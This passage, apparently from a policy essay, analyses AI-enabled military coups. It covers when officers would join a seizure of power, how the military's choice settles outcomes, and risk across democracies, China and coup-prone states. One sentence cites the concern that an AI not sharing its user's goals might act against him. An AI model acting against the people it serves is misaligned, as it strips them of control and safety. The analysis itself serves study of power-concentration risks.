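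| Situation | V | B | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable army, ordinary prize | 4 | 5 | 93% |
| Army loses its privileges | 0 | 5 | 67% |
| Comfortable army, much larger prize | 4 | 20 | 47% |

The greater power that AI offers might go to very few people. Forethought points out that a ruler with enough loyal AI could replace even the people who helped him win. A colonel who understands this has less reason to join a general's coup, and the army has less reason to support it. Distrust of the AI could also discourage plotters. 80,000 Hours notes that a system that doesn't reliably share its user's goals might act against him.

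### Starting a seizure, serving in one and settling one

The sceptical case mainly concerns whether officers will start a seizure of power. It has much less bearing on whether a leader will use the military in one, or whether the military's choice will settle the result. Suppose presidents start 80 of every 100 attempts, and officers and company leaders start ten each. Presidents might still use soldiers in all 80 of theirs, and the army's decision to obey, resist or stand aside could settle nearly every attempt.

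Some arguments have opposing implications. Because a president has an easier route to power than officers do, officers are less likely to act first but more likely to receive an unlawful order. Obedient machines would make it easier for a leader to use force, but would also leave the army with less choice.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts disaster from concentrated power should explain why the available means of correction would fail. Someone who predicts a general's coup would have to explain why the president couldn't dismiss him or cancel his access to AI, why other units wouldn't resist and why officials would keep working. Forethought answers that the plotters would have much better AI than everyone else. Without that advantage, a general would face most of the obstacles that plotters have always faced.

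### Three kinds of country

The answers also depend on the country. These are rough judgements about the next several years, before robots can replace most soldiers:

| Country | Will officers start a seizure? | Will a leader use the military in one? | Will the military's choice settle one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies that lead in AI | Very unlikely | Unlikely, but a greater risk | Probably, if a leader tries |
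| Party-states such as China | Very unlikely under a secure leader | Likely, if anyone challenges the leader | Mainly during a succession |
| Coup-prone states that import AI | Likely in some of them | Fairly likely | Usually |

In a democracy such as the United States, officers would have to overcome their own norms and the president's legal advantages to seize power. A disputed election or a lost war could quickly change their calculations, but either would still give a president more opportunities than a general.

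Davidson thinks China and Russia are at very high risk of an executive coup because their leaders have already completed half or more of the steps. He thinks that in China this might look more like cementing the present system than like a coup. Xi Jinping's purges have left few generals who could organise against him. But if the army's machines took orders from him alone, whoever held the access keys when he died might decide who succeeded him.

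Soldiers in coup-prone states already launch coups without AI, so the question is how much AI will add. Using a chatbot to draft the announcement wouldn't make a coup AI-enabled, because an officer could have written it anyway. AI would matter more if it replaced a planning staff or shut down the government's communications. A comment on the LessWrong version of *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* suggests that the states most at risk have weak administrations, a few critical computer systems they depend on, poor control of their armies and no relationship with the leading AI companies.

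That would leave them poorly defended. Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase were among the first companies that Anthropic allowed to use Mythos to repair their software. A poor country's telephone network or finance ministry may have to wait much longer for similar help, while plotters can download any open model. Rich countries could refuse to sell powerful AI to governments and armies that might misuse it, but Davidson expects this only to delay their access until China sells its own.
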